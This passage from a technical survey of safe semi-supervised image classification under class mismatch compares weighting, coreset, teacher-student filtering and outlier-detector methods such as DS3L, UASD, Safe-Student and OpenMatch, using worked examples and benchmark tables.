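where g_V is the gradient of the validation loss, gᵤ the gradient of the example's unsupervised loss, and H the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves. Replacing H⁻¹ with the step size η turns this into the one-step rule.

The two estimates can even have opposite signs. In the earlier example, the one-step rule raised the weight of A. Suppose the Hessian has rows (10, 3) and (3, 1), and the validation gradient is (1, 0). Then H⁻¹ has rows (1, −3) and (−3, 10), and A's rate becomes −(0.5 − 0.6) = +0.1, so a higher weight for A increases the loss. The first step on A would lower the first parameter, but once training settled, that parameter would be slightly higher than before.

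The full Hessian is too large to invert, with more than two trillion entries for a network with 1.5 million parameters. Ren and colleagues therefore computed the exact inverse for the last layer only and treated the earlier layers as fixed. In one test on CIFAR-10, this gave an error of 4.43%, only slightly lower than the 4.51% they got by replacing the inverse with the identity matrix, which makes the estimate essentially a one-step rule.

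The weights themselves seemed to help more. With 250 training labels on CIFAR-10, they lowered the error of UDA, a consistency method similar to FixMatch, from 8.76% to 5.53%. But the outer problem used another 1,024 validation labels, about four times as many as the classifier trained on. UDA without the weights reached 5.87% with 1,000 training labels and 5.51% with 2,000, so adding the validation labels to the training set might have produced much of the gain. The weights lowered FixMatch's error only from 5.23% to 5.05%.

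The method is also sensitive to its settings. With 4,000 labels, multiplying the step size for the weights by ten raised the validation error from 3.42% to 6.16%, a much larger change than the half-point improvement over UDA with the same number of labels. None of these tests deliberately included unseen classes, so they show that learned weights can compensate for wrong pseudo-labels, but not that they protect against unlabeled examples from unseen classes.

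### Batch normalization

Giving a truck a weight of zero does not always remove its influence. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales each feature by subtracting its mean over the current batch and dividing by its standard deviation. A truck in the batch changes both numbers, so it changes how the network processes the animals.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 for animals and 10 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. In a batch of only animals, two animals with feature values of −1 and 1 keep those values after normalization. If half the batch consists of trucks, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 5.1, so the same two values become −1.18 and −0.78. The difference between them shrinks from 2 to about 0.4. The network also stores running averages of the mean and standard deviation for use on new images, so the distortion can persist after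 training.

Zhao and colleagues proposed using the learned weights to compute the mean and standard deviation. If every truck has a weight of 0 and every animal a weight of 1, the animals are processed as though the trucks were absent. This protection depends on the weights being accurate. A simpler precaution is to stop updating the running averages on unlabeled data, but in their experiments this removed only part of the harm.

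*How Out-of-Distribution Data Hurts Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022), the conference version of the work by Zhao, Killamsetty and colleagues, separates two kinds of harm. Pictures of clothing, which look nothing like digits, hurt a digit classifier only if it used batch normalization. Images close to the boundary between classes, such as averages of two different digits, hurt the classifier with or without it.

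On the six-animal task, the 2020 version reports that the one-step form of the method beat L2RW by 4.5% at a mismatch ratio of 75%. Weighted batch normalization cannot explain this lead, because Zhao and colleagues froze batch normalization for all methods in that test. A more precise gradient cannot explain it either. They had criticized DS3L for its rough one-step approximation and built a version with higher-order terms, but their one-step version sometimes did better. The clusters may matter more, since accuracy fell without them.

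Their method also needed few labels for the outer problem. On MNIST at 50% mismatch, accuracy was stable with as few as 25 validation images and did not improve beyond 1,000. By contrast, Ren and colleagues' results kept improving up to 5,000. One possible reason is that there are far fewer weights to estimate with one per cluster than with one per example.

### Choosing a subset

RETRIEVE either keeps or drops each unlabeled example instead of weighting it. The examples it keeps form a coreset, a small subset of the unlabeled data meant to represent all of it. Killamsetty and colleagues define the best coreset as the one that gives the lowest loss on the labeled examples after one training step. Finding it exactly is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general), so RETRIEVE builds the coreset one example at a time.

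RETRIEVE scores each candidate example by multiplying the product of its gradient and the labeled gradient by the step size and the weight of the unsupervised loss. DS3L uses the same alignment rule. In the two-parameter example, RETRIEVE would choose A before B. After each choice, it recalculates the labeled gradient at the parameters that the examples chosen so far would produce, so the next choice accounts for their contribution.

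RETRIEVE reduces the computation needed for selection by using just the last layer's gradients and choosing a new coreset only once every 20 passes through the current one. Because it trains on a fraction of the images, it can be faster than ordinary semi-supervised learning. In the timing test where VAT took 30.2 hours and DS3L took 88.5, RETRIEVE took 17.3.

On the six-animal task, RETRIEVE was about 0.5 percentage points more accurate than DS3L at 25% mismatch and 1.4 points more accurate at 50%. On MNIST at 50%, the two were practically equal. These figures are averages over three runs. The same four researchers wrote the RETRIEVE paper and the paper on batch normalization, so the evidence that DS3L performs worse comes largely from one group with competing methods. On clean CIFAR-10 data, discarding images made FixMatch train 3.8 times as fast but lowered its accuracy by 0.7 points.

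The coreset's fixed size can also force bad choices. If it has to contain 30% of the unlabeled images and only 25% show animals, at least a sixth of the coreset must come from unseen classes. DS3L has no such quota and can reduce every weight. RETRIEVE uses the labels twice, as DS3L does, but GLISTER, a related bilevel method described in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), selects its subset by performance on a held-out validation set.

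### Uncertain pseudo-labels in regression

For a model that predicts a number, such as a person's age from a photograph, a pseudo-label can be slightly or badly wrong. Sun and colleagues give each pseudo-label ŷ an estimated variance σ² and use the loss

(ŷ − f(x))²/σ² + ln σ²

where f(x) is the model's prediction. A large σ² reduces the influence of the pseudo-label, while the second term prevents the model from declaring everything uncertain.

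Minimizing this loss directly over σ² sets the variance to the squared difference between ŷ and f(x). But a large difference can mean either that the pseudo-label is wrong or that the pseudo-label is right and the prediction is wrong, in which case the model should learn from the example. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a small network to estimate σ², judging its estimates by how much they helped on a separate batch of labeled examples. They proved that, with one-step updates, this amounts to making the gradients from the two batches point in similar directions.

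Their experiments on IMDB-WIKI, a collection of face photographs with ages, show how much this outer problem matters. The table gives the average error, in years, when 5% and 10% of the training data are labeled.

| Training method | 5% labeled | 10% labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled data only | 10.17 | 9.25 |
| Pseudo-labels with equal weights | 9.51 | 8.86 |
| Uncertainty learned without an outer problem | 9.91 | 9.56 |
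| Uncertainty learned with the outer problem | 9.18 | 8.54 |

When 10% of the data was labeled, learning the uncertainty without an outer problem did worse than training on the labeled data alone. The bilevel version beat this labeled-only baseline at all three label ratios on each of three datasets. Several competing methods fell below the baseline on at least one of these datasets. The unlabeled examples came from the same datasets as the labeled ones, so the tests did not cover unfamiliar data.

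### Cheaper solvers

Most of the extra time in DS3L goes into differentiating through a training step, which involves second derivatives of the loss. Sun and colleagues reduced this work by differentiating only through the last layer. On one graphics card, a step took 91.6 milliseconds, versus 83.0 for the same model without learned uncertainty, and used only 17 MB more memory. DS3L's threefold training time therefore seems to come from its particular algorithm, not from bilevel learning in general.

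In *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning*, Nguyen and Ta (2026) removed the second derivatives. In their setting, every training example has a label, but many labels are wrong. A second model corrects the labels, guided by a small set of reliably labeled examples. Their first version combined two ordinary gradients, one that lowers the loss on the reliable labels and another that keeps the main model close to its best fit on the corrected labels.

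On CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, that version achieved a low loss on the reliable labels but much lower test accuracy than the slower original method. Nguyen and Ta attributed this to overfitting the small reliable set. DS3L's safeness theorem would not rule out such an outcome, because it covers only the loss on the training labels.

The final method, EBOMLC, mixes the predictions of both models in the loss on the reliable labels and adjusts the balance between the two gradients according to how well they align. It was more accurate than the methods it was compared with and trained faster than the original. Pseudo-labels are also noisy labels, so the solver might speed up a method like DS3L. But correcting a label assumes that one of the available classes is right, which is false for a truck if none of the classes includes trucks.

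## UASD and Safe-Student: filtering with a teacher model

DS3L tests each unlabeled image by its effect on the labeled loss, which roughly triples the training time. A faster approach uses a teacher, a model whose predictions on the unlabeled images determine which ones the student trains on and with what targets. The student is the classifier people use after training. These methods have no proof of safety, so the evidence for them is their accuracy on test images.

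### Two ways to build a teacher

FixMatch uses the current network as its own teacher, so any mistake the network makes goes straight into its targets. One way to get a steadier teacher is to average over training. The average can be over predictions, in which case training stores the past class probabilities for each image. It can also be over weights, as in a method called Mean Teacher. After every step, the teacher's weights move slightly toward the student's:

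θ_teacher ← α·θ_teacher + (1 − α)·θ_student

With α = 0.999, the teacher reflects roughly the last thousand steps. Averaging weights requires a second copy of the network and an extra forward pass for each unlabeled image, while averaging predictions requires only storage.

The other way is to train a separate network as the teacher, usually on the labeled examples first. The teacher's mistakes can then differ from the student's, but this requires a second training run.

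### UASD: averaging the network's past predictions

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Distribution Mismatch*, proposed Uncertainty-Aware Self-Distillation (UASD), in which the teacher is the average of everything the network has predicted so far. An epoch is one pass through the training data. In epoch t, UASD treats each unlabeled image x as follows:

1. It averages the class probabilities from all earlier epochs with equal weight: q(x) = (1/t) Σ pⱼ(x), for j from 0 to t − 1.
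2. It takes the largest probability in q as the image's confidence, c.
3. It compares c with a threshold τ, which is the average confidence on held-out labeled images of the seen classes. Training recomputes τ every epoch.
4. If c is below τ, the image contributes nothing to the loss. Otherwise the network trains to reproduce q.

The full loss is

H(y, p) + w(t) · 1[c ≥ τ] · H(q, p)

where p is the network's current prediction, y a true label and H the cross-entropy. The first term covers the labeled images and the second the unlabeled ones. The weight w(t) starts low because the early averages contain little information. Training one model to reproduce another's probabilities is called distillation, and here the network distills its own history.

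The averaging reduces overconfidence when the network's predicted class changes between epochs. Suppose it predicts "horse" for a truck in six of ten epochs and "deer" in the other four, each time with a probability of 0.97 and the remainder spread evenly. Each prediction would pass FixMatch's threshold of 0.95, but their average gives 0.58 to "horse" and 0.39 to "deer", so the truck probably fails the filter. If the network predicts "horse" for a real horse with a probability of 0.97 in all ten epochs, the average is also 0.97.

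The soft target limits the harm even when an image of a truck passes the filter. The cross-entropy H(q, p) is lowest when p equals q, so if the truck's average prediction for "horse" is 0.58, training pulls the network's probability for "horse" toward 0.58, whereas a hard pseudo-label would pull it toward 1.

Averaging cannot help when the network makes the same mistake in every epoch. If it classifies a truck as a horse with probability 0.97 in all ten epochs, the average probability is also 0.97.

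Earlier methods used exponential averages, which favor recent epochs. With a decay of 0.6 per epoch, the last five epochs supply 92% of the average, so a few epochs of agreement are enough to produce a confident average prediction. UASD weights all epochs equally, which avoids this problem but makes the average slow to correct early mistakes. If the network classifies a difficult image of a dog as a cat through epoch 300, then classifies it correctly with the same confidence, "cat" stays ahead in the average until about epoch 600.

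The filter also discards many images of the seen classes. Because τ is the average confidence on such images, some must fall below it unless all have the same confidence. If seven of ten animal images have a confidence of 0.99 and three have 0.60, τ is 0.87 and the filter rejects those three.

### UASD's results

Chen and colleagues built on Oliver and colleagues' code and first repeated their six-animal experiment. As the mismatch increased, error rose steeply for most of the six competing methods but much less for UASD. They measured error both at the point of lowest validation error and as the median over the last 20 epochs. Most competitors did worse on the second measure because their accuracy fell late in training, while UASD's results were about the same on both.

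Three larger tests used 100 labels per class. The third took its labeled images from CIFAR-100 and its unlabeled images from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives error rates averaged over five runs.

| | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 + TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen classes | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Mismatch ratio | 50% | 50% | 86.5% |
| Labeled only | 39.8% | 61.6% | 48.3% |
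| Pseudo-labels | 43.3% | 62.4% | 53.3% |
| Mean Teacher | 41.0% | 60.5% | 49.7% |
| SWA | 37.7% | 58.0% | 44.6% |
| UASD | 35.9% | 57.2% | 42.8% |

UASD beat the labeled-only baseline by 3.9, 4.5 and 5.5 points, while pseudo-labeling fell below the baseline in all three columns. But SWA, which averages the network's weights during training and has no filter for unseen classes, achieved more than half of UASD's gain in every column. Averaging therefore seems to account for much of the improvement. It might also improve a model trained only on labeled data, but the comparison doesn't test this.

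Tests of UASD's parts on CIFAR-10 agree with this. Replacing the soft targets with hard labels raised the error considerably. Removing the filter but keeping the soft targets also raised it, though the results stayed "in a reasonable range". Removing both gave the highest error. Averaging every 10 or 100 epochs also did worse than averaging every epoch.

Setting the threshold requires a held-out labeled set, which Chen and colleagues describe as 10% of the training data. If that means 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the six animal classes would supply about 3,000 held-out labels, more than the 2,400 used for training. The filter also acts only after an image has passed through the network, so a rejected truck image can still distort batch normalization. A later section covers a controlled test of unseen-class harm that He and colleagues ran on UASD.

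### Safe-Student: scoring images by energy

UASD's filter relies on class probabilities, which depend only on the differences between class scores. *Safe-Student for Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning With Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data* (He, Han and colleagues, 2022) replaces these probabilities with a different teacher measure, energy-discrepancy, and uses the rejected images instead of dropping them.

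The energy of an image with scores z₁, …, z_K is

E(x) = −T · ln Σ exp(zₖ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature, which *CATCHFed* (2025) gives as 1 in general use. High scores mean low energy. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed treating inputs with high energy as out-of-distribution, because softmax confidence can be arbitrarily high for such inputs.

In *Diverse Teacher-Students for Deep Safe Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Mismatch*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) describe Safe-Student's score as an energy difference computed from the model's scores, and they consider it more precise than a confidence threshold. The last column of this table illustrates such a difference by showing how much the energy rises when we leave out the highest score, with T = 1.

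| Image | "Horse" score | Other five scores | Highest probability | Energy | Rise without the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 10.1 | 5 each | 0.97 | −10.13 | 3.52 |
| Truck A | 5.1 | 0 each | 0.97 | −5.13 | 3.52 |
| Truck B | 2.0 | 0 each | 0.60 | −2.52 | 0.91 |

The energy separates the horse from truck A, although the softmax gives both a probability of 0.97. The energy difference separates only truck B, which has no clear top class. Adding a constant to all of an image's scores lowers every energy computed from them by that constant, so the constant cancels in the difference. The difference in the table equals −ln(1 − highest probability), so it ranks images exactly as confidence does. Telling the horse from truck A requires a score that depends partly on the level of the energy, or one that also uses a second set of scores.

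### Using the rejected images

The teacher's score divides the unlabeled images into those suspected to belong to seen classes and those suspected to belong to unseen ones. The student trains on the labeled images and the first group, guided by the teacher. For the second group, Safe-Student pushes the student toward a uniform prediction, which for six animals means a probability of one sixth each (Ma, Gao and colleagues, *Rethinking Safe Semi-supervised Learning*, 2023). The method then alternates between teacher and student in rounds.

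Banitalebi-Dehkordi, Gujjar and Zhang (2022), in *AuxMix*, write out a loss with the same uniform target. Up to the weight it gets in training, the loss for one image is

−(1/K) Σ ln pₖ

Truck A's loss under this formula is 4.28, and the minimum is ln 6, or 1.79, reached when the probabilities are equal. Training on truck A therefore lowers its "horse" score, which FixMatch would have raised, and moves the prediction toward "none of these". FixMatch's objective has no term that does this. The change should make other trucks easier to detect in the next round.

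*AuxMix* also reports the harm that such a loss has to counteract. With 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, FixMatch reached 95.7% accuracy when its unlabeled images also came from CIFAR-10, but only 58.5% when they were 100,000 images from TinyImageNet.

The uniform target makes a wrong rejection more costly, however. Suppose the student gives a blurry horse a probability of 0.5 for "horse" and 0.1 for each other animal. UASD would simply lose this image if its filter rejected it. The uniform target pushes the "horse" score down, with two thirds of the force with which the correct label would have pushed it up. (With cross-entropy, that force is the gap between the predicted probability and the target, here 0.33 against 0.5.)

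Safe-Student's test on CIFAR-10 used 400 labeled images from each of the six animal classes and 20,000 unlabeled images from all ten classes, according to *SSB* (2023), which adopted the same protocol. At a mismatch ratio of 0.3, the unlabeled set has 14,000 animal images and 6,000 others. At 0.6 it would have 8,000 and 12,000. Because the total is fixed, raising the ratio also reduces the number of animal images, the same confound as in DS3L's tests.

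He and colleagues report that Safe-Student did much better than the previous best methods on several datasets. This does not establish that it is safe, because a method can beat others and still do worse than training on labeled data alone. *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) found that traditional methods usually fell below that baseline on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, once the mismatch ratio passed 50%. The section on *CaliMatch* (2025) gives Safe-Student's scores in a later comparison.

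### What SAFER-STUDENT changed

The same four researchers revised the method a year later in *SAFER-STUDENT for Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning With Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023). They blamed poor detection of unseen classes on unsuitable scores, uncalibrated models and the small number of labels. They replaced the energy-discrepancy with Discrepancy with Raw, a general framework for building scores. To counter confirmation bias, the tendency of a model to grow more certain of its own wrong pseudo-labels, they added a weighted loss for the images that the teacher assigns to seen classes.

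The third change was an "energy-bounded" loss to calibrate the student on images suspected of belonging to unseen classes. A uniform target fixes the probabilities but not the energy. For example, six scores of 5 and six scores of 0 both give every animal a probability of one sixth, but their energies are −6.79 and −1.79. Both outputs match the uniform target perfectly, so training on it does not push the energy of trucks above that of horses. If the filter depends on the level of the energy, a loss that limits the energy directly trains the quantity the filter uses.

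### Mistakes that teacher and student share

All these methods can reinforce their own filtering mistakes. If the teacher accepts an image of a truck as a horse, the student learns to classify similar trucks as horses. In UASD, the student's new predictions enter the average used to filter the next epoch, while in Safe-Student, the student takes part in the next round. The truck and similar images then pass the filter more easily. If a horse is wrongly rejected, the model can become less confident that it is a horse with each round.

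Wang and colleagues, who include Safe-Student's first author, argue that this bias accumulates when a single model both classifies seen classes and detects unseen ones. The model is trained for accuracy on the seen classes, so detection can get worse while classification improves. Ma and colleagues similarly note that using the rejected images depends on how accurately the method identified them, and that this accuracy falls when there are few labels.

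A stricter filter starts the process with fewer mistakes. The next table shows an example with 20,000 unlabeled images, assuming that a loose filter keeps 80% of animals and 20% of trucks, and a strict one keeps 40% of animals and 5% of trucks.

| Mismatch ratio | Filter | Animals kept | Trucks kept | Trucks among kept images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Loose | 11,200 | 1,200 | 10% |
| 30% | Strict | 5,600 | 300 | 5% |
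| 60% | Loose | 6,400 | 2,400 | 27% |
| 60% | Strict | 3,200 | 600 | 16% |

The strict filter discards well over half of the useful images. It keeps mostly images that the network already classifies with confidence, so training on them changes the network little. If the network already gives an image of a horse a 0.97 probability of being a horse, the pseudo-label's gradient on the "horse" score has a magnitude of only 0.03. The strictest filters therefore stay close to the labeled-only baseline, which makes them safe but means they gain almost nothing from the unlabeled data.

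Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this loss of difficult seen-class images "feature starvation". They also compared the direction of the gradients from unlabeled images with the direction that the true labels would give. Gradients from unseen-class images were mostly perpendicular to the true-label direction, so those images acted more like noise than like a consistent push the wrong way. The gradients that did point the wrong way came largely from difficult seen-class images with wrong targets. On this evidence, rejecting an animal and then training on it as an unknown can do more harm than letting a truck through, although letting many trucks through still harms training.

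Their method, GGR, therefore leaves the filter alone and corrects the gradient. If the unlabeled gradient g_u has a negative product with the labeled gradient g_s, GGR removes the opposing part:

g_u − [(g_u·g_s)/‖g_s‖²] g_s

With a labeled gradient of (1, 0) and an unlabeled gradient of (−0.4, 0.3), the corrected gradient is (0, 0.3). DS3L would have reduced this example's weight, losing the 0.3 as well. GGR improved the methods it was added to in most but not all settings. It guarantees that a small enough step in the corrected weights lowers the loss on the current labeled batch. This guarantee concerns training loss and, like DS3L's, gives little assurance about performance on new images once the network fits its labels.

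Another compromise is to leave doubtful images unassigned. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sets two energy thresholds. It trains the classifier on images below the lower threshold as members of seen classes and on images above the higher threshold as outliers, and it assigns those in between to neither group. Its main task is detecting unfamiliar images, and a difficult image of a seen class, such as a horse, may still never be used to train the classifier.

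### Separating the two tasks

*Diverse Teacher-Students* gives each task its own teacher and student. One pair sorts images into the K seen classes. The other has an extra class for everything unseen. Together the two teachers give each unlabeled image an uncertainty score

s = γ(1 − m) + (1 − γ)u

where m is the first teacher's highest probability, u the second teacher's probability for the extra class, and γ a weight between 0 and 1. Every unlabeled image trains the second pair as a member of the extra class, with weight s. The first pair uses an image's pseudo-label only if m exceeds both a fixed threshold and s.

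The separation is incomplete, especially at the start. Both pairs begin as copies of one network trained on the labeled images, which include no examples of the extra class. The initial training can therefore only teach the network to give that class a low probability. The first scores must come mainly from 1 − m, the classifier's lack of confidence, so a truck that looks convincingly like a horse gets a low s. The second condition on m is also weak. With γ = 0.5, an image with m = 0.95 cannot have an s above 0.525, so even a truck that the second teacher is certain about would pass the condition.

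Ma and colleagues also add a class for unseen images, but within one network. They noticed that the features of unseen-class images cluster together even when the images show different things, apparently because the network relies on colors and edges when it finds no familiar object. Their method averages the features of each seen class into a prototype, marks images far from every prototype as unseen, and gives the marked images a prototype of their own. Otsu's method sets the distance cutoff automatically by splitting the images into two groups. It does this even when the data contain no unseen classes, in which case some seen-class images would end up in the extra class.

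### Costs

None of these methods solves a bilevel problem, so they avoid DS3L's extra differentiation, but most need more models or stages than FixMatch.

| Method | Models in training | Stages | Settings and data for the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| UASD | One network | One | Held-out labels for the threshold |
| Safe-Student | A teacher and a student | Rounds of teacher and student training | A cutoff on the energy-discrepancy |
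| *Diverse Teacher-Students* | Two teachers and two students | 1,000 epochs on the labels (for CIFAR-10), then joint training | A confidence threshold and γ |
| *AuxMix* | A network and an averaged copy | Training to recognize rotated images, then the main training | A cutoff on similarity to the seen classes |

UASD only has to keep a running average of each image's class probabilities, not its old networks. This takes a megabyte or two for CIFAR-10, and would take about 5 gigabytes for 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes.

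### Teachers that learn from other data

A teacher is less likely to share the student's mistakes if it learned from something other than the same few labels. *Semi-Supervised Learning via Weight-aware Distillation under Class Distribution Mismatch* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced weight-aware distillation, which gets its knowledge from a contrastive representation. A network learns this representation without labels, typically by giving similar features to two altered copies of one image and different features to different images. The method then transfers this knowledge to the classifier, using weights that favor what helps with the seen classes.

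Du and colleagues also divided the harm from unlabeled data into two parts. Pseudo-labeling error comes from wrong labels on seen-class images, such as a dog labeled "cat". Invasion error comes from unseen-class images that enter training as members of a seen class, such as the truck labeled "horse". They proved that the two errors together bound the classifier's risk, and that their method has a tight upper bound. This upper bound does not by itself show that the method beats the labeled-only baseline, whose risk may be lower than the bound.

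Vision-language models are another source of knowledge. The best known, CLIP, learned from images paired with text and can compare a photograph with a written description such as "a photo of a horse". SE-CLIP, the method in *Semi-Supervised Adaptation of Vision-Language Models for Image Classification* (2026), uses CLIP to choose pseudo-labels for aerial and satellite scenes. It compares each image with fixed text descriptions of the classes and trains only a small number of added parameters. The student's mistakes cannot change these descriptions, which serve as reference points for the pseudo-labels, but the protection is partial because the image features can still change.

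A safe filter must both choose among known classes and recognize images that fit none of them. *Beyond Retraining* (2025) uses vision-language models to filter out unknown classes without any training. It addresses open-set domain adaptation, in which a model trained on one kind of image, such as photographs, must adapt to unlabeled images of another kind, such as drawings, some of which show unknown classes. A semi-supervised method could use such a filter before training begins, so the student's mistakes would not affect the filtering.

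SE-CLIP depends on descriptions that distinguish the classes well, and its performance is limited when classes look very similar and words cannot distinguish them. A fixed filter with that weakness would keep making the same errors however much the student learned.

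## OpenMatch: adding outlier detectors to the classifier

UASD and Safe-Student filter unlabeled images with the scores of a classifier trained only to choose among the seen classes. An outlier head is an extra output layer trained to estimate whether an image belongs to any seen class. It shares the classifier's encoder (the part of the network that turns an image into a list of features), so it adds few parameters. However, the labeled data contain only seen classes, so the head has to learn to detect outliers without labeled examples of them.

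### MTCF: one outlier score per image

Yu, Ikami and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Curriculum Framework for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, gave each image a single outlier score between 0 and 1. Their method, MTCF, works as follows:

1. It gives every labeled image a target score of 0 and every unlabeled image a target of 1, although many unlabeled images belong to seen classes.
2. It trains the outlier head to predict these targets.
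3. From the tenth epoch on, it replaces each unlabeled image's target with the head's own prediction after every epoch.
4. After 100 epochs, it starts training the classifier as well, using the labeled images and the unlabeled images with low scores.

The third step works because a network trained with a high learning rate is slow to memorize wrong targets. An unlabeled horse resembles labeled horses, whose target is 0, so the head might predict 0.6 for it. That prediction becomes its new target, and the next prediction can be lower. An unlabeled truck resembles no labeled image, so its prediction stays near 1.

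Yu and colleagues used all ten CIFAR-10 classes as seen classes, with 250 labels in total, and added scene photographs from another dataset, LSUN, to the unlabeled data. The table compares MTCF's accuracy with that of MixMatch, the semi-supervised method that MTCF applies to the images it keeps.

| LSUN images added | Mismatch ratio | MixMatch | MTCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4% | 88.2% | 84.8% |
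| 5,000 | 10% | 83.0% | 86.2% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 76.3% | 86.7% |
| 20,000 | 31% | 70.3% | 85.8% |

MTCF's accuracy hardly depends on the number of outliers, but with only 2,000 of them it did worse than using no filter. Yu and colleagues blame the cutoff, which they set with Otsu's method and which that method can misplace when seen-class images far outnumber the outliers. Yu and colleagues did not include a labeled-only baseline.

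### OpenMatch: one detector per seen class

*OpenMatch* (Saito, Kim and Saenko, 2021) replaces the single score with a separate detector for each seen class. The horse detector, for example, estimates the probability that an image is a horse rather than anything else. Unlike softmax probabilities, these estimates don't have to add up to 1, so all of them can be low for a truck. An ordinary classifier on the same encoder still chooses among the seen classes.

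Let dⱼ be the probability from the detector for class j. For a labeled image of class y, the detector loss is

−ln d_y − ln(1 − max dⱼ), with the maximum over all j ≠ y

The first term raises the probability from the correct detector. The second lowers the probability from only one other detector, whichever gives the highest. Suppose a labeled horse gets 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 from the detectors for cat, dog and horse, the three seen classes. The loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.73, and the cat detector does not contribute. With 80 classes, a sum over all the other detectors would have 79 terms favoring "no" for each term favoring "yes", so using only the detector with the highest probability keeps the two sides balanced.

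This loss trains the horse detector only to tell horses from cats and dogs, so the detector may still mistake a truck for a horse. OpenMatch therefore adds two losses on the unlabeled images.

The first is entropy minimization, which for one image is

−Σⱼ [dⱼ ln dⱼ + (1 − dⱼ) ln(1 − dⱼ)]

This loss is highest when every detector gives 0.5, so minimizing it moves each probability toward 0 or 1, whichever is closer. A value of 0.3 moves toward 0 whether or not the image is an outlier, so the loss can reinforce mistakes, as pseudo-labeling can.

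The second is soft consistency. OpenMatch crops the image in two random ways and penalizes the difference between the two sets of detector probabilities, d and d′:

2 Σⱼ (dⱼ − dⱼ′)²

If the horse detector gives 0.3 for one crop and 0.5 for the other, it adds 0.08 to the loss. The loss pulls the two values together without pushing either toward 0 or 1. Saito and colleagues prefer soft targets because an outlier has no labeled images near it, which makes a hard pseudo-label unreliable.

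The soft consistency loss greatly improved outlier detection, measured by AUROC, the chance that a random unseen-class image gets a higher outlier score than a random seen-class one. On CIFAR-10 with 50 labels per class, and before any use of FixMatch, the loss raised AUROC from 60.5% to 81.3%. Applying the same kind of loss to the classifier instead of the detectors gave only 70.6%.

### When FixMatch starts

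For the first 10 of its 512 epochs, OpenMatch trains only with these losses and the classifier's usual loss on labeled images. After that, it sorts the unlabeled images once per epoch. It checks each image with the detector for the classifier's top class and treats the image as an outlier if the detector gives less than 0.5. FixMatch then trains only on the remaining images.

An image therefore has to pass two tests before its pseudo-label is used in training. *FedBARE* (2026) lists the same tests for FedOpenMatch, which trains a model across separate devices: a classifier confidence of at least 0.95 and a detector probability of at least 0.5.

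Suppose the classifier gives a truck scores of 4.6 for "horse" and 0 for "cat" and "dog". The probability of "horse" is then 0.98, so plain FixMatch would train on the truck as a horse. The horse detector gives the truck 0.3, so OpenMatch rejects it. The table adds three more images that the classifier labels as horses.

| Image | Probability of "horse" | Horse detector | FixMatch | OpenMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
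| Typical horse | 0.98 | 0.9 | Trains on it as a horse | Trains on it as a horse |
| Truck | 0.98 | 0.3 | Trains on it as a horse | Rejects it |
| Horse seen from behind | 0.98 | 0.4 | Trains on it as a horse | Rejects it |
| Blurred horse | 0.70 | 0.8 | Skips it | Skips it |

In the third row, the second test costs OpenMatch a correct pseudo-label.

### The original experiments

Saito and colleagues tested OpenMatch on CIFAR-10, with the six animals as seen classes, on CIFAR-100 with two splits, and on ImageNet-30, a set of larger photographs in 30 classes. The table gives error rates on the seen classes, averaged over three runs.

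| Dataset (seen / unseen classes) | Labels per class | Labeled only | FixMatch | MTCF | OpenMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 50 | 35.7% | 43.2% | 20.3% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 100 | 30.5% | 29.8% | 13.7% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 400 | 20.0% | 16.3% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (55 / 45) | 50 | 37.0% | 35.4% | 33.5% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (55 / 45) | 100 | 27.3% | 27.3% | 27.9% | 24.1% |
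| CIFAR-100 (80 / 20) | 50 | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.1% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (80 / 20) | 100 | 34.7% | 34.1% | 33.6% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet-30 (20 / 10) | 130 | 20.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 10.4% |

OpenMatch beat the labeled-only baseline in all eight settings, by 3.2 to 25.3 percentage points. FixMatch was clearly worse than the baseline in the first setting.

The lead over FixMatch is less certain, because FixMatch did far better in later tests. *IOMatch* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2023) reports a 7.1% error for FixMatch on the same six animals with 25 labels per class, half as many as in the first row. Saito and colleagues had shortened the training for both methods and used two unlabeled images per labeled one instead of FixMatch's usual seven. These settings may have hurt FixMatch's accuracy more than OpenMatch's. *IOMatch* also reports each method's result from its best epoch, which hides any later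 drop in accuracy.

Saito and colleagues also tested the detectors on kinds of outliers absent from the unlabeled training data. In the CIFAR-10 test, models had to separate animals from house numbers, scenes and other photographs. With 100 labels per class, OpenMatch's average AUROC was 95.0%, compared with 80.8% for a model trained only on the labeled images and 91.6% for a model trained with all the animal labels. On ImageNet-30, with six other datasets as outliers, OpenMatch reached 87.1% and the fully labeled model 91.3%. Training with some outliers can therefore help a model detect new kinds, but it did not always make up for having fewer labels.

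### Too few labels to train a detector

With very few labels, the detectors can do more harm than the outliers. When Li and colleagues ran OpenMatch on the six animal classes with four labels per class, its accuracy was 43.6%, compared with 81.6% for FixMatch, which has no outlier detector.

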